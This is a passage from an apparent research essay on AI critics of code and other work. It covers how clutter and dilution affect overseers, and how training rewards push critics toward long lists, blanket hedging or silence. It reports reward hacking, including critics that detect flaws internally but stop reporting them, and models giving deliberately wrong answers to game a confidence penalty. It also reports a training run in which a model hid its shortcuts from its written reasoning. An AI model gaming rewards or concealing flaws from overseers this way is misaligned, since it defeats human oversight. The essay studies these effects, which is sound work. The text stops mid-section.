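Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

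Other researchers have questioned how general the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many misses were slips of the hand by people who had got used to answering "no" quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught most of these mistakes. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, found that this option helped much less with more realistic images of luggage.

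A written remark is easier to notice than a shadow on an X-ray, since it states what is wrong and often where. The analogy with reading X-rays fits best when an overseer skims. An overseer who has read 49 unimportant remarks may spend only a second or two on the fiftieth, which is not long enough to understand a remark such as "the comparison points the wrong way".

Lack of time can have a similar effect even without clutter. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about overloaded reviewers, cites evidence from patent offices. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Nitpicks that use up the time an overseer has for each piece of work could do harm in the same way, even if the overseer reads every remark and trusts the critic.

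Programmers describe something similar. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 blog articles and online discussions about code review, and built a theory with 67 links between causes and effects. In this theory, a heavier load makes reviewers look less deeply and makes them less willing to do the job well, but distrust of AI-written code makes them read it more closely. These are hypotheses drawn from opinions, some of them from people who sell code review tools. Still, they show that experienced people expect effects in both directions.

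### Dilution

Even a reader who notices the serious remark may give it less weight because of the remarks around it. *The dilution effect* (Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, 1981) describes this pattern in people making predictions about a stranger. When the researchers added irrelevant facts to a relevant one, people's predictions became less extreme, as though they had averaged the facts instead of ignoring the irrelevant ones.

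Experiments on drug advertisements come closer to a critique, because they mixed serious warnings with minor ones. American drug advertisements must list side effects. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six studies, with about 3,000 participants, that compared lists of serious side effects with lists that also included minor ones. People who read the longer lists judged the side effects less severe overall, even though those lists included every serious side effect on the shorter ones.

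If overseers read critiques the same way, a program with one fatal flaw and nine small ones would seem better than a program with only the fatal flaw. That would be the strongest form of the third premise. But the participants were rating overall severity, which encourages averaging. An overseer looking for any reason not to run the program needs only one good reason, and the small flaws shouldn't weaken it.

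The dilution effect also doesn't always occur. In *The dilution effect: judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?* (1996), Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger traced part of it to the assumption that people mention things for a reason. The effect can disappear when readers have grounds to drop that assumption, as people who have used a critic for a week probably do. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (2000), Peters and Rothbart found that irrelevant details can even strengthen a judgement if they fit it. A list of untidy names and missing comments fits the idea of a careless programmer, so it could make a reader more likely to believe that the program also deletes the wrong files.

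### AI overseers and longer explanations

More and more of the readers are AI models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on an AI overseer's decision of reading another AI's account of how it reached its answer. The account defended the work rather than attacking it as a critique would. The study is useful here because the researchers changed only the account and kept the work and the evidence the same.

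In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and a recommendation, which they must accept or reject. Half of the recommendations break one of the user's requirements, and an excerpt always reveals the problem, here a complaint about an $80 meal. The recommendation comes with no explanation, a four-step summary, a seven-step walkthrough of each requirement, or an eight-step version with an added claim that the requirement in question was double-checked. That claim is false whenever the recommendation is bad.

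Across 4,551 usable judgements, the five models almost never missed a bad recommendation. They rejected 99.3% of bad recommendations when there was no account and 100% when there was either of the two longest accounts. In 98% of these rejections, they named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. The models therefore almost always noticed the one damaging excerpt among seven, even beside eight steps of reassurance. However, the excerpt was not well hidden, because each one was labelled with its topic and whether it was favourable. The researchers suggest testing buried errors next.

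The longer accounts did harm in the other direction, by making some overseers reject good recommendations.

| Overseer | Good recommendations rejected, no account | With the longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

Pooled across the models, the share of good recommendations rejected rose from 39% to 60% as the account became more detailed. Much of this rise came from excerpts that didn't name the restaurant they were about, which the overseer gave as its reason in about 60% of the wrongful rejections. When the researchers added the name to each excerpt, Qwen's rejection rate with the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. But the three open models still rejected more good recommendations as the account became more detailed, while the two Claude models hardly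 changed.

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to claims of checking rather than to length, partly because rejections stopped rising between the seven-step account and the eight-step one. This is weak evidence because the two accounts differ by only one step. Whatever the cause, the overseers demanded more proof before accepting any recommendation, but were no worse at telling good ones from bad.

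A long critique could push an AI overseer the same way, so that it acts on nearly every serious remark but also on many trivial ones. By the researchers' figures, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, the detailed account was worth having only if missing an error was about 15 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a good recommendation. Qwen's stated confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so a person who reviewed only the decisions it was unsure about would find few of its mistakes.

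### Critiques damaged one property at a time

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked trained experts to critique AI-written video descriptions, and a model used the critiques to correct the descriptions. The researchers then trained a model on the results. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage the critiques in one way at a time, and repeated the training with each damaged set.

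In one test, the model had to pick the better of two descriptions of a video, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training with the experts' checked critiques, it was right 89.8% of the time. When the critiques said what was wrong but not how to correct it, accuracy fell to 67.2%. It fell to 56.6% when they left out a necessary correction, and to 47.1% when they contained a false one. The model's own descriptions and critiques also got worse in all three cases, and false corrections did the most harm on every measure.

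This is good evidence that the quality of critiques matters when a model learns from them, but it provides little evidence about the effect of burying a serious remark. To make a critique inaccurate, the researchers usually replaced a correct point with a wrong one. They did not hedge correct points or surround them with trivial remarks. They also measured how well a model performed after training, whereas an overseer has to make a decision about one piece of work.

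### People who judge a paper from an AI critique

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had to score a machine learning paper with an AI critique in front of them. A conference had rejected the paper, and its original reviewers had disagreed sharply, giving it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique of the paper without giving a score. Four researchers then each assessed the critique, scored the paper and explained why.

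All four found this easier than writing a normal review. Two of them chose to consult the paper, which suggests that the other two were content to score it from the critique alone. This supports the argument's first premise, that overseers rely on critiques, more than it supports the third. The study used only one paper and one critique, so it can't show which kinds of remark readers overlook, and the researchers present it only as a test of whether the procedure is workable.

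Their procedure does include a question that could keep a serious remark from being diluted by the others around it. Besides asking whether a criticism is true and whether the critic has understood the work, they want somebody to ask whether the problem justifies its influence on the decision. A reader who has to answer that for each remark must weigh the remarks separately instead of averaging them.

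### The curl reports

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received AI-written criticism on a large scale. The project used to pay people who reported security holes. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours on each report.

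At those rates the team spent at least 30 hours for each real vulnerability. Stenberg complained about the lost time and the strain on volunteers, not that the team had overlooked a genuine report. The team investigated every report, much as the OpenAI contractors had to decide about every remark. Readers who check everything probably lose a great deal of time to clutter but miss few serious flaws, at least until they give up.

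In a sense curl did give up, since it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, a decision Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. But AI-written reports were already improving. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg had praised a researcher's long list of problems found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. By April 2026, better AI critics had left the maintainers with more to read than before. Stenberg wrote that worthless reports had mostly given way to a flood of ordinary ones, many of them very good, which took up hours of every day.

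### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment could test the third premise by showing overseers the same serious remark, word for word, and changing only what surrounds it. Nobody seems to have published one with AI critiques. Saunders and colleagues varied the number of remarks, but they asked readers to list flaws, not to make a decision. The drug advertisement studies have the right structure but don't involve AI critiques.

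The work could be short programs like the one that deletes backups. Each overseer would get a program and a critique, then either approve the program or send it back with instructions on what to change. The critiques would come in several versions.

| The serious remark | The other remarks | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | How often overseers act on the remark by itself |
| Plain | Three nitpicks | A little clutter |
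| Plain | Nine nitpicks | A lot of clutter |
| Plain | Nine generic remarks | Whether generic remarks are easier to skip |
| Plain | Nine false alarms | Loss of trust |
| Plain | Nine hedged nitpicks | Whether doubt elsewhere makes the serious remark stand out |
| Hedged | Nine hedged nitpicks | Hedging everything |

The position of the serious remark should vary at random, because a reader who stops after three remarks will always see the one at the top. If readers failed to act on the serious remark only when it came late, the cause would be limited time or patience. Distrust or dilution would be more likely if they failed to act on it even when it came first.

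A test should measure whether the overseer's instruction would fix the flaw, not just whether the overseer sends the program back. It must also include correct programs whose critiques contain the same nitpicks and false alarms. Without them, an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, as Qwen nearly did.

Serious flaws should be rare, perhaps in one program in ten, or overseers will expect one in every critique. Each overseer should also see only one version of the critiques throughout, because people learn to ignore an alarm from its track record. A reader who alternated between good and bad critiques would have no reason to distrust the critic in particular.

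The experiment would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of action, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements of flawed programs. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 per version. A fall from 90% to 62%, which in the earlier worked example would cancel the whole benefit of going from five remarks to ten, takes only 33.

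If each overseer reviewed 40 programs, four of them flawed, it would take 50 overseers to collect 200 judgements of flawed programs for each version. At ten minutes per program, comparing two versions would take about 670 hours of paid work, and comparing all seven about 2,300. The actual numbers would be somewhat higher, because several judgements from one person are not fully independent. The scientists who rated AI reviews for Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours, so an ordinary research project could compare the serious remark alone with the same remark among nine nitpicks. AI overseers could review all seven versions in an afternoon, although the restaurant study suggests that the results would depend on the model.

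A company that runs an AI code reviewer could do a rougher version of this experiment without recruiting anyone. It could hide the nitpicks on a random half of the changes it reviews and compare how often developers fix the serious problems in each half. These developers would be working to real deadlines, unlike the contractors, who were given 50 minutes.

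## How training makes critics wordy, hedged or silent

The argument's fourth premise was that ordinary training leaves trivial, vague and hedged remarks in place and may add to them. CriticGPT is evidence against a sweeping version of this premise, because it made fewer nitpicks and false alarms than ChatGPT and caught more bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimated, by rough extrapolation, that it would have taken 30 times as much initial training to produce the same gain in planted bugs caught. But their contractors had instructions to mark down nitpicks and usually knew where a bug was. Rewards that lack these safeguards can push a critic towards long lists, constant hedging or silence.

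### Ratings that favour length

Training can strengthen behaviour that nobody meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form. Raters often find complex answers hard to judge and tend to rate longer answers higher, so a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score longer answers higher too.

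*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which ordinary reward models scored longer responses higher even when the extra text did not help. In 2024, researchers estimated how much length affected an AI judge's comparisons of chatbots and subtracted that effect. The corrected results matched rankings based on people's votes more closely.

A reward model could pick up this bias even from raters who don't care about length, because long answers are often more complete and length is much easier to detect than completeness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separated the two by isolating one feature of an answer at a time. Reward models and AI judges chose the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the more structured version 89.5% of the time. On average, the features studied had a positive correlation with the trained models' preferences (+0.36) and a weak negative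 one with people's (−0.12). The models departed from human preferences on vagueness and jargon in more than half of cases. A critic trained on such verdicts might learn to give vague advice in a structured format.

Some newer reward models have the opposite length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a language model to rewrite solutions to school maths problems at two to three times their length without changing the answer, then had reward models choose between a correct solution and an incorrect one.

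| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is short | Accuracy when the correct solution is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

Correcting for length raised the last model's accuracy on long correct solutions to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones. The same correction left DeBERTa at about 46% on both, slightly worse than guessing, so it seems to have removed useful information along with the bias.

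These studies concern answers rather than critiques, and a long critique usually makes more separate claims than a long maths solution. Still, we can no longer safely assume that a reward model favours length. Training a critic against one of the newer reward models could cut useful remarks as well as padding.

### Four critics under five rewards

Suppose four critics review the same ten programs, five of which have a serious flaw. All the numbers are invented.

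- The long-list critic makes ten remarks per program. It finds four of the five flaws and raises 20 false alarms.
- The short-list critic makes two remarks per program. It finds three flaws and raises two false alarms.
- The hedging critic makes the same remarks as the short-list critic and adds "may possibly" to every one.
- The silent critic approves everything.

| Reward | Long list | Short list | Hedges everything | Says nothing | Highest score |
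|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per remark, from a rater impressed by length | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Long list |
| +1 per flaw found | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Long list |
| +1 per flaw found, −2 per false alarm | −36 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Says nothing |
| +1 per flaw found, −2 per false alarm stated plainly | −36 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Hedges everything |
| +3 per flaw found, −1 per false alarm, half of either if hedged | −8 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | Short list |

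If training doesn't penalize false alarms, a critic gains by raising 18 of them to find one more flaw. If the penalty for a false alarm is twice the reward for finding a flaw, a critic can score higher by staying silent about a serious flaw even when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If hedged errors are exempt from the penalty, the critic gains by adding "may possibly" to every claim, because hedging doesn't reduce its reward when it is right.

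If wording doesn't affect the reward, the short list earns more than the long list or silence as long as the penalty for a false alarm is between one eighteenth and one and a half times the reward for a found flaw. That range is wide, but it depends on the critic's skill. If the short list contained one serious flaw and four false alarms, silence would earn more once the penalty exceeded a quarter of the reward for a found flaw. Critics are least skilled when training begins, so a penalty suited to the finished critic may train it to stay silent before its skill improves.

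The reward in the last row halves both gains and losses for a hedged remark, so any remark worth making earns more when stated plainly. A critic that learned this perfectly would never hedge, even when expressing doubt would help the reader. The long list's 76 true but trivial remarks earn points in the first row and have no effect on its score in the other rows. Only a penalty for nitpicks, or for remarks in general, would remove them.

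### How a critic learns to approve bad work

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured how a reward can silence a critic. Their models read short Python functions and answered either "correct" or "buggy". A model that answered "buggy" had to give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. Because no set of tests can prove that a function is right, the models received a reward of b for every verdict of "correct", even on a buggy function. They received r for each counterexample that a program confirmed by running the function on it, and nothing for a failed one.

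If a model's counterexamples work with probability p, reporting a bug earns p × r on average, while approving the buggy function earns b for certain. Reporting pays better when

p × r / b > 1.

One of the models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an approval. When the ratio was 0.95, just below the threshold, both code models ended up reporting at most 3% of the buggy functions. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed this way in code, logic puzzles or school maths.

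A ratio slightly above 1 was still risky. At 1.25, bug reports fell nearly to zero before they began to recover, and they were still rising when training ended. Stopping at the low point would have produced an almost silent critic, even though the reward favoured reporting bugs. The drop occurred because the models learned to approve the correct functions in the training set, which made them approve buggy ones too.

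Rewarding the models too much for finding bugs had the opposite effect. At a ratio of 3, the two models judged only 45% and 52% of correct functions to be correct after 100 steps of training, down from 80% and 74% at the start. At a ratio of 2, the figures were 79% and 78%.

A critic's success rate can rise with practice, but only while it keeps trying. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, a model that had first practised under a reward for verified answers alone kept giving the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. When the same model was trained with the lower reward from the start, that rate fell to between 4% and 15%.

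The researchers also examined the internal activations of ten collapsed puzzle models. A simple classifier of those activations, which they had fitted before this training, still told the two kinds of puzzle apart, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. The models still represented the distinction but had stopped reporting it. A critic that fails to report a flaw may therefore have detected it and learned not to mention it, although the researchers did not run this test on code. All their models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they ran each code setting only once.

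### Rewarding a critique that leads to a correct revision

One remedy is to reward a critic based on the results of its critique. A second model, the reviser, writes an answer, reads the critique and tries again. The critic gets a reward if the new answer is right, so padding and politeness don't increase the reward unless they help the reviser. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this method, called CTRL, for code, and checked the revised programs by running them in a sealed environment.

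In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this reward alone was not enough. They trained critics of maths solutions, using small Qwen2.5 models as both critic and reviser. Critics rewarded for a correct revision became too cautious. Their critiques led the reviser to spoil fewer right answers, but not to fix many more wrong ones. Rewarding improvement over the original answer gave similar results. This is unsurprising because the critic cannot change the original answer, so the same critiques get the highest reward either way.

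The researchers then tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and 0 otherwise. This made the critic too aggressive. Suppose an objection leads the reviser to correct half the wrong answers and spoil half the right ones. A critic that is 80% sure an answer is right gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for approving it and 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.18 for objecting, so it does better by objecting even though the answer is probably right.

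Under the simple reward for a correct revision, approving this answer earns 0.8 and objecting earns 0.5. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would then do best to approve everything if more than half of the answers are right. About two thirds were right in these early experiments, which may be why the critics became so cautious.

Critique-RL solves this in two stages. The critic first earns a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second stage it earns a reward for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a further term keeps it from drifting far from what it learned in the first stage. These are the results for the smaller model on MATH, a set of competition problems:

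| Critic | Correct final answers | Correct verdicts on the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation training only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Critique-RL, second stage without the verdict reward and the extra term | 47.3% | 77.7% |

The critic became much better at judging answers, but the final answers improved less. Knowing that a solution is wrong doesn't tell the reviser how to repair it. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, critics trained only by imitation lowered the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for correct verdicts and successful revisions, and *ReCrit* (2026) sets a separate reward for each of the four ways an answer can move between right and wrong.

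A critic can earn this reward without writing a good critique. The reviser might have corrected the answer on a second attempt anyway, and *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) warns that a good final response does not prove the critique caused the gain. Comparing the result with a revision made without a critique would show how much the critique helped. The critic might also solve the problem itself and write out the answer for the reviser to copy. An overseer would then have a second answer to judge but no explanation of what was wrong with the first.

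Generic remarks are harder to remove. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images, gives no reward for feedback that brings no observable improvement, to keep the critic from learning to make generic remarks. This should work for critiques that are entirely generic. But a critique with nine generic remarks and one useful one still earns the full reward if the reviser makes the right correction.

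When a critic is rewarded for successful revisions, the model that revises the work processes every line of the critique. If the reviser can find the one useful remark among ten, the critic has no incentive to leave out the other nine, and a human overseer may stop reading before reaching the useful one. The reward therefore reduces missed flaws but does little about flaws buried in a long critique. Limiting how much of the critique the reviser may read would make its reading more like a human overseer's.

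### Known flaws and work without flaws

Rewarding a critic for finding flaws that the trainers already know about makes it harder for the critic to impress a rater with style alone. But if the trainers don't penalize false alarms, the critic can get more reward by listing everything it can think of. It can also learn which kinds of flaw people tend to plant, as CriticGPT did. And if the trainers count every remark that matches no known flaw as a false alarm, the critic loses reward for pointing out real flaws they missed, and learns not to mention them.

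Critics also need to see correct work in training, because otherwise nothing teaches them to recognize it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one code model only on buggy functions, at the same ratio of 1.25 that had nearly silenced it before. After ten steps it reported 92% of buggy functions, compared with 26% when the training set included correct ones. By step 30 it also called every correct function buggy.

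The CriticGPT result that training on unaltered code produced worse critics doesn't necessarily contradict this, because nobody had established that the unaltered code was flawless. Flawless training examples have to pass a much stricter check than a person's opinion, such as an extensive set of tests. Such a check is practical during training even when a deployed reviewer has none.

The proportion of flawless examples also matters. If nine in ten are flawless and the reward counts correct verdicts, a critic that approves everything scores 90%. Giving flawed and flawless work equal total weight would lower its score to 50%.

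In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) used flawless cases to check how often a critic raised false alarms, although they did not train it. The critic, based on GPT-4 Turbo, examined statistical models. Each time it suspected that a model didn't match the data, it wrote a short program to measure the mismatch, and a statistical test estimated how often a mismatch that large would arise by chance. One model predicted radon levels in houses but ignored which floor each measurement came from. Only five of the critic's 20 criticisms passed the test, and four of those identified the missing floor information. A critic without the test recommended generic extensions, and a reviser that followed them often added every available variable, including two irrelevant ones.

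When there was no real mismatch, the false-alarm rate followed the threshold the researchers had chosen. The more criticisms the critic proposed, the stronger the evidence each one needed. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time, but dividing the 5% among them keeps that chance below 5%. A training reward could similarly require more evidence for each remark as the list grows. Remarks about code seldom come with such a clear measure of how likely they are to be false alarms, so researchers would have to find a substitute.

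### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of penalising hedges, a trainer can ask the critic to state a probability and reward it for being accurate about its own doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for models that answer questions. Their reward adds the usual point for a correct answer to a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = o − (q − o)²,

where q is the stated confidence and o is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the true chance of being right is p. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise, so its expected reward is

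p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it says 70%, 0.45 if it says 50%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. An honest model's expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by finding better answers. Scores that are highest on average for honest reports are called proper scoring rules.

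*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over readers who each require a different level of confidence before relying on an answer. This reward suits a critic whose overseers would lose different amounts by relying on a wrong critique.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, once with their reward and once with a reward for correctness alone.

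| Measure | Correctness only | Correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| AUROC on other question sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's figures are what we would expect if it stated certainty about every answer, like critic C in the earlier example. The new reward closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other question sets the gap fell less, from 0.46 to 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

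If the Brier penalty has too much weight relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score better by giving wrong answers on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that is 70% likely to be right scores −0.21 on average if it reports its confidence honestly, but 0 if it gives an absurd answer with no confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding one point for correctness prevents this only if the penalty has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 3, the formula implies that a deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds. They found that models did this selectively on practical datasets. In a critique, the equivalent would be a remark that the critic knows to be false and marks as almost certainly wrong.

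Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that all favor reporting confidence honestly but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Models tended to make whichever error was penalized less. A trainer worried about overconfident critics could choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more, and would probably get critics that hedge slightly too much.

Applying the method to critiques creates a problem that single answers don't have, because a critic chooses how many remarks to make. If the rewards for separate remarks add up, a remark with an honestly stated probability p of being right earns p² on average, so adding one never lowers the expected total. Ten remarks that each have a 20% chance of being right earn 0.40 in total, nearly as much as the 0.49 for one remark with a 70% chance. The critic would be well calibrated but would give readers too many remarks to check.

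Nitpicks would score even higher if the reward counted every true remark as right. The critic could state with 99% confidence that the backup function contains the number 86400, and receive a reward of 0.98. The critic should therefore give the probability that the remark reports a serious flaw. A fixed penalty per remark would then remove most of the padding. With a penalty of 0.25, a remark raises the critic's expected reward only if that probability is above 50%, and with a penalty of 0.04, only if it is above 20%. A trainer could set the lower penalty for work where a missed flaw would do great harm.

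An overseer also reads the sentences around the number. A critic could learn to give an accurate 70% and still write "may possibly" in every remark, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the words and the number agree.

### When a penalty changes only the wording

Penalising long critiques or the word "may" is simpler than judging whether a remark is worth including or its uncertainty is justified. But a critic can satisfy such a penalty by changing its wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. A critic penalised for calling points "minor" could start calling them "important", which would exaggerate nitpicks it had previously labelled honestly. A critic penalised for the number of remarks could combine three into one paragraph.

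*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during a training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the model's safety report. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned ones by the end.

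In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any released model, and it concerned private reasoning, whereas a critique is written for a reader. Cutting words from a critique can save the reader time. But after penalising hedges, a trainer should check whether more of the plainly stated remarks are now wrong.

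## Choosing which remarks to show

A developer can shorten a critique without changing the critic's training, by deleting some remarks, merging others and hiding the details of the rest. The critic can also make this selection itself if instructed to. Either way, someone has to decide what makes a remark worth showing. OpenAI published a rule for this in December 2025, when it described its code reviewer.

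### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, because programmers bypass a noisy tool, which then catches nothing. Their reviewer was part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which newer models have since overtaken. It could read the whole project and run code. Plain GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the researchers gave it the same access, so some of the gain in precision didn't reduce recall. The rest of the gain depends on the reviewer's instructions, which can range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

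The researchers want the reviewer to make remarks that maximise this value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Checking a remark takes the reader effort whether or not the remark is right. A false alarm can do further harm, for instance when a programmer "fixes" code that was correct. Even a true remark can have negative value. The researchers give the example of a remark about a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

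At OpenAI, where the reviewer examines every pull request, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. They often made these changes with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written alone, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, though people who react may not be typical. None of these figures measures the flaws that a less selective reviewer would have reported. The researchers say that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, but they give no number.

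OpenAI uses a different kind of checker to train models that write code, one designed to catch as many mistakes as possible. The researchers accept that it is over-sensitive because a false alarm in training doesn't waste a programmer's time or reduce their trust. The training checker can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. The researchers warn that a single checker used for both training and review could fail at both, partly because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious or mannered for people to work with.

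### When a remark is worth showing

OpenAI's rule implies a minimum probability for each remark. Let p be the probability that the remark is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, C the cost of checking it and F the cost of a false alarm. The remark is worth showing when

p × S − C − (1 − p) × F > 0.

Collecting the terms with p gives p × (S + F) > C + F, so the condition is

p > (C + F) / (S + F).

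Suppose that checking costs 5 and a false alarm costs 10, in any unit.

| Cost saved if the remark is right | Show it when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 4 | Never |

For a style point worth 4, the formula gives a threshold of 15/14, or 107%, which no probability can exceed. Even if the point is certain to be true, the reader spends 5 checking it to gain 4. A remark is never worth showing if the reader would spend more checking it than it could save.

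A filter based only on confidence will therefore hide uncertain but serious warnings. Suppose a critic is 30% sure that the backup function deletes the newest files, a flaw worth 100, and 99% sure that 86400 should be a named constant, a point worth 4. The warning has a value of 30 − 5 − 7 = 18, and the nitpick has a value of about −1. A filter that requires 50% confidence hides the warning and shows the nitpick. A filter based only on severity is no better, since it would show a warning about a flaw worth 100 that is only 5% likely to exist, and that warning has a value of −9.5.

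The threshold also depends on the reader. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 50 because programmers would soon switch the critic off, a flaw worth 100 should be shown only if its probability is above 37%. In training, where checking takes almost no effort, counting a false alarm as a loss of 1 would lower the threshold to about 1%. This could explain why OpenAI wants its training checker to be over-sensitive.

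Both the probability and the severity used in the rule can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that giving their reviewer more computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms, so a company can improve the probabilities to some extent by paying for more computation. Severity ratings may be harder to improve, since the scientists who rated the same remarks for Kim and colleagues often disagreed about them. If a critic inflates the severity of a style point from 4 to 100, the remark will pass the filter.

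The rule also values each remark separately, so it ignores the chance that extra remarks will distract the overseer from a serious one. Suppose a critique contains one remark that is certainly correct and worth 100 if the overseer acts on it, which would happen 90% of the time. Nine more remarks, each with a value of 2, all pass the rule and together add 18. But if they lower the chance that the overseer acts on the serious remark to 62%, they reduce its expected value by 28, and the critique is worse with them. A developer would have to guess the size of this effect. The rule also counts a flaw twice if two remarks report it, although the second remark adds nothing once the programmer has fixed the flaw.

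### Checking old remarks before looking for new ones

A system can look for evidence that settles whether a remark is correct, instead of estimating it. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system, EquiReview-R, for reviews of AI papers. It starts from a long review by another AI reviewer, E3. In an earlier collection of reviews, the researchers had found that 96.3% of the remarks in such long reviews had never been confirmed, narrowed or rejected. A previous system for refining reviews left all of these remarks unchanged, because it only revisited remarks that already had a provisional verdict.

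EquiReview-R works in four steps.

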